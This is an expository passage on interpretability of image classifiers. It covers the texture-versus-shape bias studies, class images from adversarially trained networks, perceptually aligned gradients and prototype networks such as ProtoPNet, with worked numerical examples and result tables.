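BagNets show that a network can classify images using only local patches, but other networks might still use shape. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested this with pictures in which shape and texture conflict, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They made 1,280 such pictures from 160 photographs of objects and 48 textures, covering 16 categories. All four networks in the study had classified the original photographs and textures correctly.

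Ten people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and then clicked on one of 16 icons. The instructions did not mention shape or texture. The researchers counted only answers that matched one of the two cues:

| Observer | Answers matching the shape | Answers matching the texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
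| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

They then replaced the textures in ImageNet with the styles of randomly chosen paintings and trained ResNet-50 on the result. The network's share of shape answers rose to 81%. It still used global average pooling, so that kind of readout does not force a network to follow texture. Comparing class images from the two versions of ResNet-50 would be informative. If both sets were full of fragments, the readout would be the more likely cause.

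Texture bias became the standard account of how convolutional networks classify photographs, but later work found several problems with the mixed pictures. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue that the texture fills the background as well as the object and often contains pieces of shape. They add that the icons people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to answer by shape.

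Pooling averages local scores over the whole image, so the background can change which class scores highest. Suppose that in the 2 × 2 grid, a cat's head fills one quarter with a local "cat" score of 3, and elephant skin in all four quarters has a local "elephant" score of 1. The average is 1 for elephant and 0.75 for cat, so elephant scores higher. If we remove the skin from the three background quarters, the elephant average falls to 0.25 and cat scores higher, although the network and the object are the same.

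Geirhos and colleagues found a weaker texture bias in a control experiment with textured silhouettes on a white background. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues removed the background texture from the mixed pictures and tested 86 networks (*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, 2025). The measured shape bias rose consistently, by about as much as training on painted textures had raised it on the original pictures.

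Many of the mixed pictures are also hard to recognise. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) let convolutional networks choose among all the ImageNet classes instead of 16 categories. The networks' answers matched the shape in only 4% of cases and the texture in 21%. Kim and colleagues add that the ratio of shape answers to texture answers does not show how well a network recognises either. A network with 8% shape answers and 2% texture answers has the same shape bias as one with 80% and 20%.

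### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one cue in ordinary photographs and measured how much accuracy remained. To disrupt shape, they cut each picture into a grid of tiles and shuffled the tiles. They called a 3 × 3 grid the suppression of global shape and a 6 × 6 grid the suppression of local shape. To weaken texture, they used a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly keeps edges. Twenty people and a range of networks classified photographs from 16 categories. The figures below are percentages of the accuracy on unaltered photographs:

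| Observer | Global shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed | Texture suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 |
| CLIP (vision transformer) | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 |

They repeated the test on all 1,000 ImageNet classes with a basic ResNet-50, scoring accuracy on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is the original accuracy. The mean score across classes was 0.62 with texture suppressed and 0.24 with local shape suppressed. In 88% of the classes, suppressing local shape lowered the score more than suppressing texture did. The exceptions included corn, zebras, guacamole and stone walls, which people would also recognise by their surface.

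"Local shape" here means the form of parts and the contours that run across a few dozen pixels, not the outline of the whole object. Shuffling an image in a 6 × 6 grid leaves only about 2% of 33-pixel patches intact, because each tile is about 37 pixels wide and a patch fits inside one at only 5 of 37 horizontal offsets and 5 of 37 vertical ones. A BagNet with 33-pixel patches should therefore lose most of its accuracy too, even though it has no information about the overall arrangement. So ResNet-50's large loss of accuracy is compatible with a strategy based on the local fragments that fill the class images.

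Part of the disagreement is over the definition of texture. Geirhos and colleagues count a picture of many bottles side by side as a bottle texture, even though each bottle has a shape. Burgert and colleagues define texture as repetitive patterns and fine surface detail, so the contour of a bottle's neck would count as local shape.

The seams between tiles are another complication because they add edges that were not in the photograph. To measure their effect, Burgert and colleagues drew the seams from an 8 × 8 shuffle onto unshuffled pictures. ResNet-50's score fell to 0.54, compared with 0.07 for the real shuffle, so the seams account for some of the drop but the broken contours account for much more.

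### Why the two designs can disagree

Cue-conflict tests show which cue wins when two disagree, while suppression tests show how much accuracy depends on each cue. The two tests can lead to opposite conclusions about the same network. Suppose a photograph of a cat gets 3 points for "cat" from its fur and 2 from its shape, and the closest rival class gets 3.2. If we replace the fur with elephant skin worth 3 points for "elephant", then "elephant" beats "cat" by 3 to 2, which looks like texture bias. But if we filter out half of the fur evidence in the original photograph, "cat" still wins with 3.5 points, whereas if we shuffle the image to remove all the shape evidence, "cat" drops to 3 points and loses, which would suggest that the network depends on shape.

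The result depends on how strong each manipulation is. A filter that removed all the fur evidence would leave only 2 points and do more harm than the shuffling. The real manipulations may also have been unequal in strength. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, smoothing left about half of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. But these measures are on different scales, so the comparison is only suggestive.

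Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to put both manipulations on one scale. They described each picture with hand-designed features and used linear discriminant analysis to find the directions that best separate 16 categories of unaltered photographs. In this space, they computed $J$, the spread between the category means divided by the spread within categories. The damage from a manipulation is

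$$1 - \frac{J_{\text{altered}}}{J_{\text{clean}}}.$$

If blurring halves $J$, for example, the damage is 0.5. The researchers compared blurring with smooth warping at similar levels of damage. All five convolutional networks lost more accuracy under blurring than under warping, which reverses the 2025 conclusion.

This result does not settle the question either. Jiang and colleagues changed the manipulations as well as the scale, using warping instead of shuffling and an ordinary blur instead of an edge-preserving filter. The blur also weakened contours, reducing two measures of shape to 0.79 and 0.57 of their original values. The damage score measures the information lost to hand-designed features, which may differ from the information lost to a trained network. The safest conclusion is that these networks rely heavily on local structure, and that the split between "texture" and "local shape"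 depends on the method.

### The same pieces, two animals

Doshi and colleagues tested sensitivity to the overall arrangement more directly. They used an image generator to make sets of 16 square tiles that form one animal, such as a wolf, in one order and another animal, such as an elephant, in a different order. They made 72 pairs covering nine animals, and a network scored a point only if it classified both pictures of a pair correctly. Random guessing would get about one pair in 81 right. A network that only adds up evidence from inside the tiles gives both pictures the same answer, so it can never score a point.

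| Network | Pairs with both animals correct |
|---|---|
| BagNets | 1.4% to 5.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 16.7% |
| Vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels | 23.6% |
| SigLIP, a vision transformer trained with captions | 77.8% |

The two transformers have similar ImageNet accuracy (76.4% and 75.0%), so ordinary accuracy is a weak indicator of this ability. The low BagNet scores also make it unlikely that networks solve the task using the seams between tiles.

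A network may also score low because the pictures imitate paintings, a style that may be unfamiliar to it. But Doshi and colleagues also compared the networks' features. In ResNet-50, two pictures made from the same tiles had more similar features than two pictures of the same animal made from different tiles, all the way to the last layer. In the later layers of a high-scoring transformer, the two pictures of the same animal had more similar features.

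Training on painted textures greatly increased shape bias in the cue-conflict test but hardly changed the anagram scores. A network can therefore learn to follow contours instead of surface texture and still be poor at combining distant parts. In DINOv2, another high-scoring transformer, the score fell sharply when a single middle layer could exchange information only between neighbouring patches, but changed little when it could do so only between distant ones.

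### Reading a texture-like class image

People decide by eye whether a class image looks like texture, and their idea of texture may differ from the network's. De Paolis and colleagues computed Gram matrices from 12 convolutional networks for 5,640 pictures in 47 categories that people had named, such as "striped" and "bumpy". They then grouped the pictures by the similarity of their matrices. The groups recovered at most about 2.7 of the 5.5 bits of information needed to identify a category. A trained classifier might extract more, but the similarities that matter most in these matrices are not the ones people name. The result may be specific to convolutional networks. *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models* (2026) compares VGG-19 with vision transformers and predicts that other convolutional networks will resemble VGG-19 more than the transformers.

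A network can use shape even when its class image is plainly texture. Suppose the bicycle network adds 1 point to the class score when the wheel, frame and saddle are in the right places. A photograph of a bicycle then scores 2.5, but an image of four wheels still scores 3, so the class image doesn't change. If a rival class scores 2 on the photograph, the network classifies it correctly only because of the extra point, since the bicycle score would otherwise be 1.5. Synthesis seeks a very high score, so the class image can leave out shape cues that help an ordinary photograph outscore rival classes.

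The class image shows that the network can reach a high score without a whole object. To test how much the arrangement of the fragments matters, one can cut the image into tiles, shuffle them and measure the score again. If the score hardly changes, the arrangement contributed little to it. The same fragments may not matter in photographs, especially since Geirhos and colleagues found in 2023 that most layers of a network process class images quite differently from photographs. Pasting a fragment into photographs of other classes would show whether it is enough to change the network's answer, and removing it from photographs of its own class would show whether the network can recognise the class without it.

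## Class images from adversarially trained networks

Adversarial training reduces static in class images by changing the network, whereas the remedies described so far change how the image is made. The procedure alters each training picture, within a small bound, in the way that most increases the loss, and trains the network on the altered picture. Gradient ascent on such a network often gives a recognisable class image without the usual constraints on the synthesis.

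### The worst perturbation for a linear classifier

Take two classes with labels $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, and a linear classifier that goes by the sign of $w \cdot x + b$. Its margin on a picture is $y(w \cdot x + b)$, which is positive if the answer is right. Suppose an attacker may change every pixel by at most $\varepsilon$. The most damaging choice moves each pixel by the full $\varepsilon$ against its weight, $\delta_i = -\varepsilon y\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i)$, and lowers the margin by

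$$\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \varepsilon \|w\|_1.$$

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used this to write adversarial training of logistic regression as minimising the average of

$$\log\left(1 + e^{\,\varepsilon\|w\|_1 - y(w \cdot x + b)}\right).$$

Ten thousand weights of 0.01 therefore incur the same penalty as a single weight of 100. An ordinary L1 penalty, which adds a multiple of $\|w\|_1$ to the loss, has a similar effect. But here the term is inside the loss, so its influence can fade once the classifier gets the training pictures right by a wide margin.

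*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) analyses a task in which one pixel is strongly correlated with the class and many others are weakly correlated with it. For example, the strong pixel might equal the class label $y$ (+1 or −1) in 95% of pictures and $-y$ in the rest, while each of 10,000 weak pixels has a mean of $0.03y$ and a standard deviation of 1. The sign of a single weak pixel gives the right class only 51% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time.

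With $\varepsilon = 0.06$, the attacker can shift the mean of every weak pixel from $0.03y$ to $-0.03y$, and the sign of their average then gives the wrong class 99.9% of the time. The strong pixel only moves from 1 to 0.94, so a classifier that uses it alone is still right in 95% of cases. A weight $w_i$ on a weak pixel adds $0.03w_i$ to the margin on average, but the attack subtracts $0.06w_i$. Adversarial training therefore sets all 10,000 weak weights to zero.

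The change in the weight image is hard to see. In the most accurate ordinary classifier, the strong pixel has about 49 times the weight of each weak one, so the weight image shows a bright dot on a nearly neutral background. That faint background determines almost all of the classifier's answers. Adversarial training leaves the dot and makes the background exactly neutral.

Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell images of the digit 5 from images of the digit 7. The one trained normally gave weight even to pixels with almost no relation to the label, and some of those weights may reflect chance patterns in the training images. Adversarial training with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ left weight on only a small number of pixels strongly related to the label.

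A sparse weight image need not look like a digit. If the bound applies to the length of the whole perturbation instead of to each pixel, the attack lowers the margin by $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$, so training against it discourages long weight vectors, much as a ridge penalty does. In *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018) trained a classifier of 3s and 7s with a strong ridge penalty. Its weights stayed close to the average 3 minus the average 7, and both digits were visible in the weight image. When every pixel could change by 0.25, it got 59% of the digits wrong, compared with 99% for the ordinary classifier of Goodfellow and colleagues, whose weight image was unreadable. On unaltered digits, the penalized classifier had an error rate of 4%, compared with 1.6% for the ordinary one. *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (2018) reports that a strong penalty also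 made the perturbations that fool a small convolutional network more meaningful to people.

Adversarial training does not necessarily remove suppressors, though. In the lamp example, the weights $(1, -1)$ give a margin of exactly 1 on every picture, and a per-pixel attack lowers it by $2\varepsilon$, so the classifier is always right if $\varepsilon$ is below 0.5 and always wrong if it is above. With the weights $(1, 0)$, the attack lowers the margin by only $\varepsilon$, and the classifier is still right about 58% of the time at $\varepsilon = 0.6$. The wall pixel therefore keeps its full weight until the attacker can change each pixel by half the strength of the lamp's signal. The weak pixels in the other example lost their weight at a smaller $\varepsilon$ because they did not cancel noise in any other pixel.

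### Readable gradients and plain gradient ascent

No formula gives the worst perturbation for a deep network, so researchers approximate it by taking a few gradient steps on the picture. They then update the network's weights using the perturbed picture.

Tsipras and colleagues adversarially trained networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a reduced version of ImageNet with a few broad animal classes. They then drew the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels of test pictures, only clipping and rescaling the values. The gradients looked like noise for ordinary networks, but for adversarially trained networks they followed the edges and other visible features of the object. Later researchers call the second kind perceptually aligned gradients.

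The researchers also followed the gradient much further than in training. On the reduced ImageNet, for example, they allowed changes of length 40 instead of 1. The result looked like a noisy copy of the original photograph with an ordinary network, but often looked like an animal of another class with a robust one.

In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) used this to make class images. They trained a ResNet-50 adversarially on ImageNet. They started each picture from a random draw from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of the class's photographs, computed at a quarter of the resolution. They then took 60 gradient steps to lower the loss for that class, keeping the picture within a distance of 40 from its start. They used no blurring, random shifts or image generator, and the pictures they display are random samples.

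Part of the result comes from the starting picture, whose class statistics can supply much of the colour and rough layout. A distance of 40, spread evenly over the picture's 150,528 values, lets each value change by about 26 brightness levels out of 255. But the method also turned hand-drawn sketches of animals into realistic-looking images, so it doesn't depend on that starting picture.

Adversarial training is not the only way to get this effect. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, tested randomised smoothing, which averages a network's output over many noisy copies of the input:

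$$\hat f(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(x + n)\right],$$

where $n$ is normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every pixel. They trained a ResNet-50 on noisy ImageNet photographs and averaged the gradient over 20 noisy copies at each step. The pictures again resembled the chosen class, but often lacked overall coherence. One for "solar dish" contained several overlapping dishes. With $\sigma = 0.25$ the ascent tended to scatter features of the class over the picture, and with $\sigma = 1$ it tended to paint a single object. So robustness may also reduce the repetition of fragments, though only if there is enough of it.

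All three groups judged by eye whether the pictures were recognisable. Santurkar and colleagues also computed two automatic scores. The Inception Score is high if a separate ImageNet classifier confidently assigns each picture to one class and the whole set covers many classes. Their pictures scored 259, compared with 233 for BigGAN, then the leading image generator, and 332 for real photographs. The Fréchet Inception Distance compares the features of synthetic and real pictures, and lower is better. Their pictures scored 36.0, much worse than BigGAN's 7.4. The researchers explain that their Inception Score is inflated because their pictures are essentially adversarial examples, which often fool other networks too.

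### Smoothness or the shape of the data

Helland and VanHoudnos (2021), in *On the Human-Recognizability Phenomenon of Adversarially Trained Deep Image Classifiers*, explain the effect by smoothness. For a small perturbation, the loss is nearly linear in the pixels, so the worst-case loss with a per-pixel bound is approximately

$$L(x) + \varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L(x)\|_1.$$

The first term positions the boundary between the classes. The second penalises steep changes, which should also keep gradient ascent from getting stuck on images that look nothing like photographs.

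To test this, they trained versions of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and made class images from random noise, with 2,048 steps and no limit on the distance:

| Training | Class images, as the researchers saw them |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | Mostly unrecognisable |
| Defensive distillation (smoothing without real robustness) | Patterns, but the class was hard to guess |
| Penalties on gradients | Recognisable features, such as tyres or a mast |
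| Three forms of adversarial training | Often recognisable objects |
| Adversarial training with an extreme smoothness penalty | Recognisability lost |

The last network classified every picture as a ship. Even among the three normal forms of adversarial training, the one with the strongest smoothing seemed to give less recognisable pictures than the other two. These results fit the idea that recognisability depends on both smoothness and a well-placed boundary, but they come from only a few pictures per network.

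Smoothness also doesn't explain the main question, which is why the gradient points in a direction that people can interpret. A linear classifier is as smooth as possible, since its gradient is the same everywhere, but its weight image can still look like random noise.

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, look for the answer in the data. Photographs fill only a thin region of pixel space, which they call the data manifold. At any photograph, some small changes lead to other plausible photographs (on the manifold), while most, such as adding static, lead away from it. The gradient $g$ splits into two perpendicular parts, so a penalty on its length splits as well:

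$$\lambda\|g\|^2 = \lambda\|g_{\text{on}}\|^2 + \lambda\|g_{\text{off}}\|^2.$$

The network needs the first part to tell the training photographs apart. It can shrink the second part without losing accuracy on those photographs, so training should remove that part before the first. The remaining part is a change from one plausible picture towards another, which people can recognise.

A stronger claim in the theory is that the gradient of the best possible classifier highlights only the parts of the picture that carry information about the class. For linear models, Srinivas and colleagues argue that the best weight on a pixel unrelated to the label must be zero. The wall pixel in the lamp example is a counterexample, so the argument needs the further assumption that such pixels are unrelated to the noise in the informative ones. Their test supports the claim in a case where this assumption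 is plausible. They added a letter A to MNIST pictures, and an adversarially trained network was much less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit.

Their main experiment used ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, trained with different methods and strengths of robustness. An autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds pictures, supplied an estimate of the on-manifold directions. To measure readability, they compared each gradient with the direction in which, according to a diffusion model, the picture becomes more typical of its class. The comparison used a similarity measure that agrees well with human judgements of images. The results fell into three regimes:

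| Regime | Sensitivity to changes | Accuracy | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak robustness | High both on and off the manifold | High | Noisy |
| Bayes-aligned robustness | Low off the manifold, still high on it | High | Closest to the diffusion model's |
| Excessive robustness | Low both on and off the manifold | Falls steeply | Less similar again |

In the third regime, training also suppresses the changes that turn one class into another, so the gradient loses the information that made it readable. The network that classified every image as a ship is an extreme case. Measuring similarity to a diffusion model is better than relying on the researchers' own impressions, but it doesn't test whether people can name the class.

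### Training for readable gradients

If robustness makes gradients readable, training for readable gradients might make a network robust. In *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023) tested this without showing the network any altered pictures. They added a term to the loss that rewards a high cosine similarity between the gradient of each class score and a target direction. The simplest targets pointed from the training picture towards the mean of the class. A more elaborate version took them from a diffusion model, using

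$$\nabla \log p(y \mid x) = \nabla \log p(x \mid y) - \nabla \log p(x).$$

The table gives ResNet-18's percent accuracy on CIFAR-10. The attacks could change an image by up to 0.5 in L2 norm, or each pixel value by up to 8 levels out of 255.

| Training | Unaltered | Length attack | Per-pixel attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradients towards class means | 81.4 | 47.3 | 11.2 |
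| Gradients from a diffusion model | 78.6 | 55.4 | 24.0 |
| Adversarial, length bound | 86.8 | 60.8 | 19.6 |
| Adversarial, per-pixel bound | 82.5 | 56.6 | 37.6 |

Training the gradients clearly produced robustness, but their meaning may not be the reason. Pointing them at one arbitrary photograph per class worked almost as well against the length attack as pointing them at the class mean (46.6%), even though a single photograph of a ship contains little information about ships in general. Some of the benefit may come from replacing erratic gradients with consistent ones. Training with smooth but meaningless target directions would help separate the two explanations.

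### The cost in accuracy

In the example with one strong pixel, robustness has a price that no amount of data can remove. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier that is right on at least 99% of unaltered pictures in that task is right on at most 19% under attack. Photographs need not behave this way, but early robust networks did lose accuracy. Two groups measured it on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures, with different networks:

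| Largest change per pixel value in training (levels out of 255) | Tsipras and colleagues | Aggarwal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 92.2% | 90.9% |
| 1 | – | 91.0% |
| 2 | 89.6% | 90.9% |
| 4 | 86.5% | 89.8% |
| 8 | 79.6% | 87.3% |

The second column comes from *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (2020), in which Aggarwal, Sinha and colleagues found that even a bound of one level gave gradients that matched the picture. A network can therefore have readable gradients with almost no loss of accuracy, if it doesn't also have to resist strong attacks. By contrast, the ImageNet network that Santurkar and colleagues used to make their class images was only 45% accurate.

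Robust networks have since become much better. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, trained a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 with 50 million extra pictures from a diffusion model, and also trained its features to resemble the diffusion model's. The transformer classified 95.1% of unaltered pictures correctly, and 72.0% when every pixel value could change by up to 8 levels. On ImageNet, a transformer that started from a strong pretrained network reached 76.9% on unaltered pictures and 55.5% with changes of up to 4 levels. Ordinary training from the same starting point would probably still give higher accuracy on unaltered pictures. Class images are most readable at a moderate level of robustness, so these more robust networks may not produce better ones.

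### Robust pictures and ordinary networks

The class images of a robust copy of a network can be a poor guide to how the original decides, even if the two usually agree. In the example with one strong pixel, the robust classifier and the most accurate ordinary one agree on about 95% of pictures. But flipping the strong pixel always changes the robust classifier's answer, while it changes the ordinary one's on fewer than 1% of pictures. A class image from the robust classifier would be clear and correct about that classifier, but almost irrelevant to how the ordinary one decides.

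Deep networks seem to share more than that. The classifier behind the Inception Score, which had ordinary training, responded confidently to the robust network's class images. Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial digits with an adversarially trained network, and an ordinary network of the same kind got 40.9% of them wrong. When they made the digits with the ordinary network, the adversarially trained one got 19.6% wrong. So some of what changes a robust network's output also changes an ordinary one's, although neither result shows that the visible part of the picture is responsible.

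Robust class images can also reveal what is in the training data. Helland and VanHoudnos found that their images for "horse" often included a rider, and about 20% of the horse photographs in CIFAR-10 have one. Santurkar and colleagues found that one robust classifier of horses and zebras apparently associated horses with blue sky. An ordinary network trained on the same photographs could also use the rider or the sky to recognize horses. Editing these features in real photographs would show whether it does.

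Adversarial training changes a network a lot even when the bound is very small and accuracy stays nearly the same, so a network trained this way is still an imperfect stand-in for the original. When every pixel value could change by 4 levels, the network that Aggarwal and colleagues trained with a one-level bound classified 34.3% of pictures correctly, compared with 0.01% for the ordinary network. Helland and VanHoudnos call class images from robust networks "human-recognizable" instead of "interpretable" because it is unclear that they explain even the robust network's own decisions.

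## Prototype networks that show training image patches

Prototype networks link each stored vector to a picture during training, whereas class images are synthesized after training and depend heavily on the synthesis method. Li, Liu and colleagues (2017) used an autoencoder to make this link in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*. Later networks for photographs used patches of training images.

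### Prototypes drawn by a decoder

In Li and colleagues' network, an encoder compresses an MNIST digit into a vector $z$ of 40 features, and a decoder turns such vectors back into pictures. The network stores 15 prototypes $p_j$ in the same feature space, so the decoder can draw them too. The score of class $k$ is a weighted sum of squared distances:

$$s_k = \sum_j W_{kj}\,\|z - p_j\|^2.$$

A prototype supports a class through a negative weight, because the score then falls as the distance grows.

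The training loss penalises wrong labels and poor reconstructions. It also has two terms that act on distances in feature space. The first pulls each prototype towards its nearest training image, and the second pulls each training image towards its nearest prototype. In a test with pictures of cars, the decoded prototypes stopped looking real when the researchers removed the first term. When they removed only the second, some prototypes became near-copies of each other.

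The network classified 99.22% of test digits correctly, compared with 99.23% for an ordinary convolutional network. Here are some of its weights:

| Decoded prototype | Weight for 2 | Weight for 6 | Weight for 7 | Weight for 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An 8 | 1.81 | 3.11 | 4.10 | −20.45 |
| A 7 | 3.64 | 2.44 | −22.36 | 4.04 |
| A 6 | 2.36 | −11.12 | 2.41 | 1.43 |
| A 2 | −13.31 | 1.72 | 1.59 | 3.18 |
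| Another 2 | −2.69 | 2.76 | −4.82 | −4.14 |

For 14 of the 15 prototypes, the most negative weight belongs to the digit in the picture. The exception is the 2 in the last row. If an image moves closer to it by one unit of squared distance, the score for 7 rises by 4.82 and the score for 2 by 2.69. Li and colleagues point out that this 2 would look like a 7 without its tail, and like an 8 if its ends were joined.

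Three other prototypes are 6s with differently shaped loops, which suggests that the network recognises three ways of writing a 6. But a weighted sum of squared distances cannot use them separately. If the weights $w_j$ add up to $w$ and $\bar p$ is the weighted average of the prototypes, then

$$\sum_j w_j\,\|z - p_j\|^2 = w\,\|z - \bar p\|^2 + \text{constant}.$$

The three 6s have weights of −11.12, −10.56 and −11.20 for their class, so they act as one prototype near their average. Together they give a higher score to an image at that average than to an exact match with any one of them.

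### From a photograph to a class score

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, report that the decoder failed to produce realistic pictures when trained on photographs. Their own network, ProtoPNet, has no decoder and uses part prototypes, ten for each of the 200 bird species in CUB-200. It classifies a photograph in five steps:

1. A convolutional network, the backbone, turns the 224 × 224-pixel photograph into a 7 × 7 grid of feature vectors.
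2. For each part prototype, ProtoPNet computes the squared distance $d^2$ to the feature vector at each of the 49 positions.
3. It converts each distance into a similarity, $\log\frac{d^2 + 1}{d^2 + \varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that keeps an exact match from scoring infinity.
4. It keeps only the highest of the 49 similarities.
5. A linear layer multiplies the similarities for all 2,000 prototypes by the weights of each class and adds them up.

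The logarithm gives extra weight to close matches. Two prototypes at squared distances of 0.01 and 1 have a total similarity of 5.3, while two at 0.505 have a total of 2.2, although the average squared distance is the same. ProtoPNet can therefore store several versions of a part without blending them like the three 6s.

Suppose a class score depends on three part prototypes. At the start of training, a prototype has a weight of 1 for its own class and −0.5 for every other class. Ignoring $\varepsilon$, the sum might be:

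| Part prototype | Smallest $d^2$ | Similarity | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head, same species | 0.01 | 4.62 | 1 | 4.62 |
| Wing, same species | 0.1 | 2.40 | 1 | 2.40 |
| Head, another species | 1 | 0.69 | −0.5 | −0.35 |
| **Class score** | | | | **6.67** |

A second, equally good wing would not raise the score, because only the best-matching position counts. With global average pooling, however, an image with four wheels could score higher than an image of a bicycle.

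Training has three stages. The first trains the backbone and the prototypes while the final layer's weights stay fixed. Its loss pulls at least one patch of every photograph towards a prototype of the right species, and pushes all patches away from prototypes of other species. The second stage, projection, replaces each part prototype with the nearest feature vector from a training photograph of its species, so that it exactly matches a position in a real photograph. The third stage retrains the final layer with a penalty that drives the weights of −0.5 towards zero. If the weight in the example reaches zero, the class score becomes 7.01.

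Projection moves the prototypes, so it can change the network's answers. Chen and colleagues prove that projection doesn't change a correct answer if the prototypes move only a little and the top class leads by a wide enough margin. With ten prototypes per class, their formula requires a lead of at least $20 \log 2 \approx 13.9$ points. This is large compared with the similarities in their example of a red-bellied woodpecker, where the head contributes 6.5 and the wing 4.4.

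### What the box shows

To display a prototype, ProtoPNet computes the prototype's similarity to all 49 positions of the training photograph it came from. It smoothly enlarges this 7 × 7 map to the size of the photograph and draws the smallest rectangle that contains the 5% of pixels with the highest similarity. It does the same for the test photograph and shows the two boxes side by side as the explanation.

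A box always appears, because the top 5% is relative to the photograph. The box marks the best match even if that match is poor, so a viewer also needs the similarity score.

A more serious problem is that enlarging the map treats each feature vector as a description of its own 32 × 32-pixel square, even though the vector's receptive field can cover the whole photograph. In *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023) tested whether the similarity depends on the marked pixels. They deleted up to 2% of the pixels, starting with those ranked highest, and measured how much of the similarity remained at the original grid position. They compared the enlarged map with PRP, which traces the similarity back through the layers of the backbone. They also counted how many prototype pictures missed the bird almost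 completely.

| Network, with a ResNet-50 backbone | Display method | Average similarity remaining | Prototypes that seem to show background |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, cropped photographs | Enlarged map | 39.0% | 2.0% |
| ProtoPNet, cropped photographs | PRP | 31.0% | 1.3% |
| ProtoTree, full photographs | Enlarged map | 98.0% | 35.4% |
| ProtoTree, full photographs | PRP | 76.5% | 0.5% |

ProtoTree is a related network that uses prototypes to choose a path through a decision tree. Deleting the pixels that its usual display marks as important hardly changed an image's similarity to a prototype. In that display, more than a third of the prototypes appeared to show background such as branches, but according to PRP almost all of them depended on the bird. The two methods differed little for ProtoPNet, probably because a bird fills most of a cropped photograph, so either display is likely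 to land on it.

Some reliance on the background may be real, though. With a VGG-19 backbone, 10% of ProtoPNet's prototypes still seemed to show background under PRP. Xu-Darme and colleagues also cite earlier work that found the opposite error, in which ProtoPNet's display hid the network's reliance on an irrelevant, watermark-like artefact. They warn that several later networks use the same display code.

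PRP also attributes a match to more than a tiny patch. For ProtoTree, the similarity fell below a fifth of its original value only after about 7% of the photograph was deleted. A small box can therefore be in the right place and still leave out much of what the network compared.

### Which property produced the match

A correctly placed box still doesn't show whether a match depends on colour, shape or something else. In *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020) found a ProtoPNet prototype that showed red, webbed feet. Its best matches among other species indicated that it stood for red feet, not webbed ones. Another prototype showed a red eye but also matched black-eyed birds with light and dark stripes around the eye.

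To explain such matches, they altered each photograph in five separate ways: shifting its hue, lowering its saturation, lowering its contrast, warping its shapes with a wave, and smoothing away fine texture. They set the strengths so that each alteration changed the backbone's features by the same average distance. A property's importance is the prototype's similarity to the original photograph minus its similarity to the altered one, at the same grid position. In the worked example, if changing the hue lowered the head's similarity from 4.62 to 2.40, hue would have an importance of 2.22. Averaging these values over the training photographs, with more weight on those that match the prototype well, gives each prototype one score per property.

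The score for the red feet depended mostly on hue and little on shape. Four prototypes for the white pelican looked much alike to people, but the measurements showed that two relied on hue, one on texture, and one on shape and contrast.

The scores don't show which hue or which texture matters. Smoothing can also affect shape, as Nauta and colleagues acknowledge. They report no significant difference between the scores from training and test photographs, but their p-values are tiny, which would ordinarily indicate a significant difference.

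### Several patches for one prototype

*This Looks Like Those* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) addresses the same ambiguity by showing several patches per prototype, so that a viewer can look for what they share. Its method, ProtoConcepts, makes each prototype a ball in feature space instead of a point. Every patch inside the ball gets the same similarity, so any training patch in it represents the prototype equally well. This makes projection unnecessary. During training, one penalty keeps the balls small, and another pulls patches of each photograph towards several prototypes of its class.

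One ProtoPNet prototype for the male ruby-throated hummingbird showed a red throat. The patches in the corresponding ball suggested a broader pattern of a grey head above a white breast, with a red or grey throat.

Ma and colleagues tried three starting radii for the balls in a network with 202 prototypes. With the smallest radius, only 61 balls contained any training patches, and removing the empty ones lowered accuracy from 85.4% to 81.5%. With the middle radius, 188 balls contained patches and accuracy stayed at 85.2%. With the largest, all 202 contained patches, but very large balls can include patches that have little in common.

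### Keeping unlike patches apart

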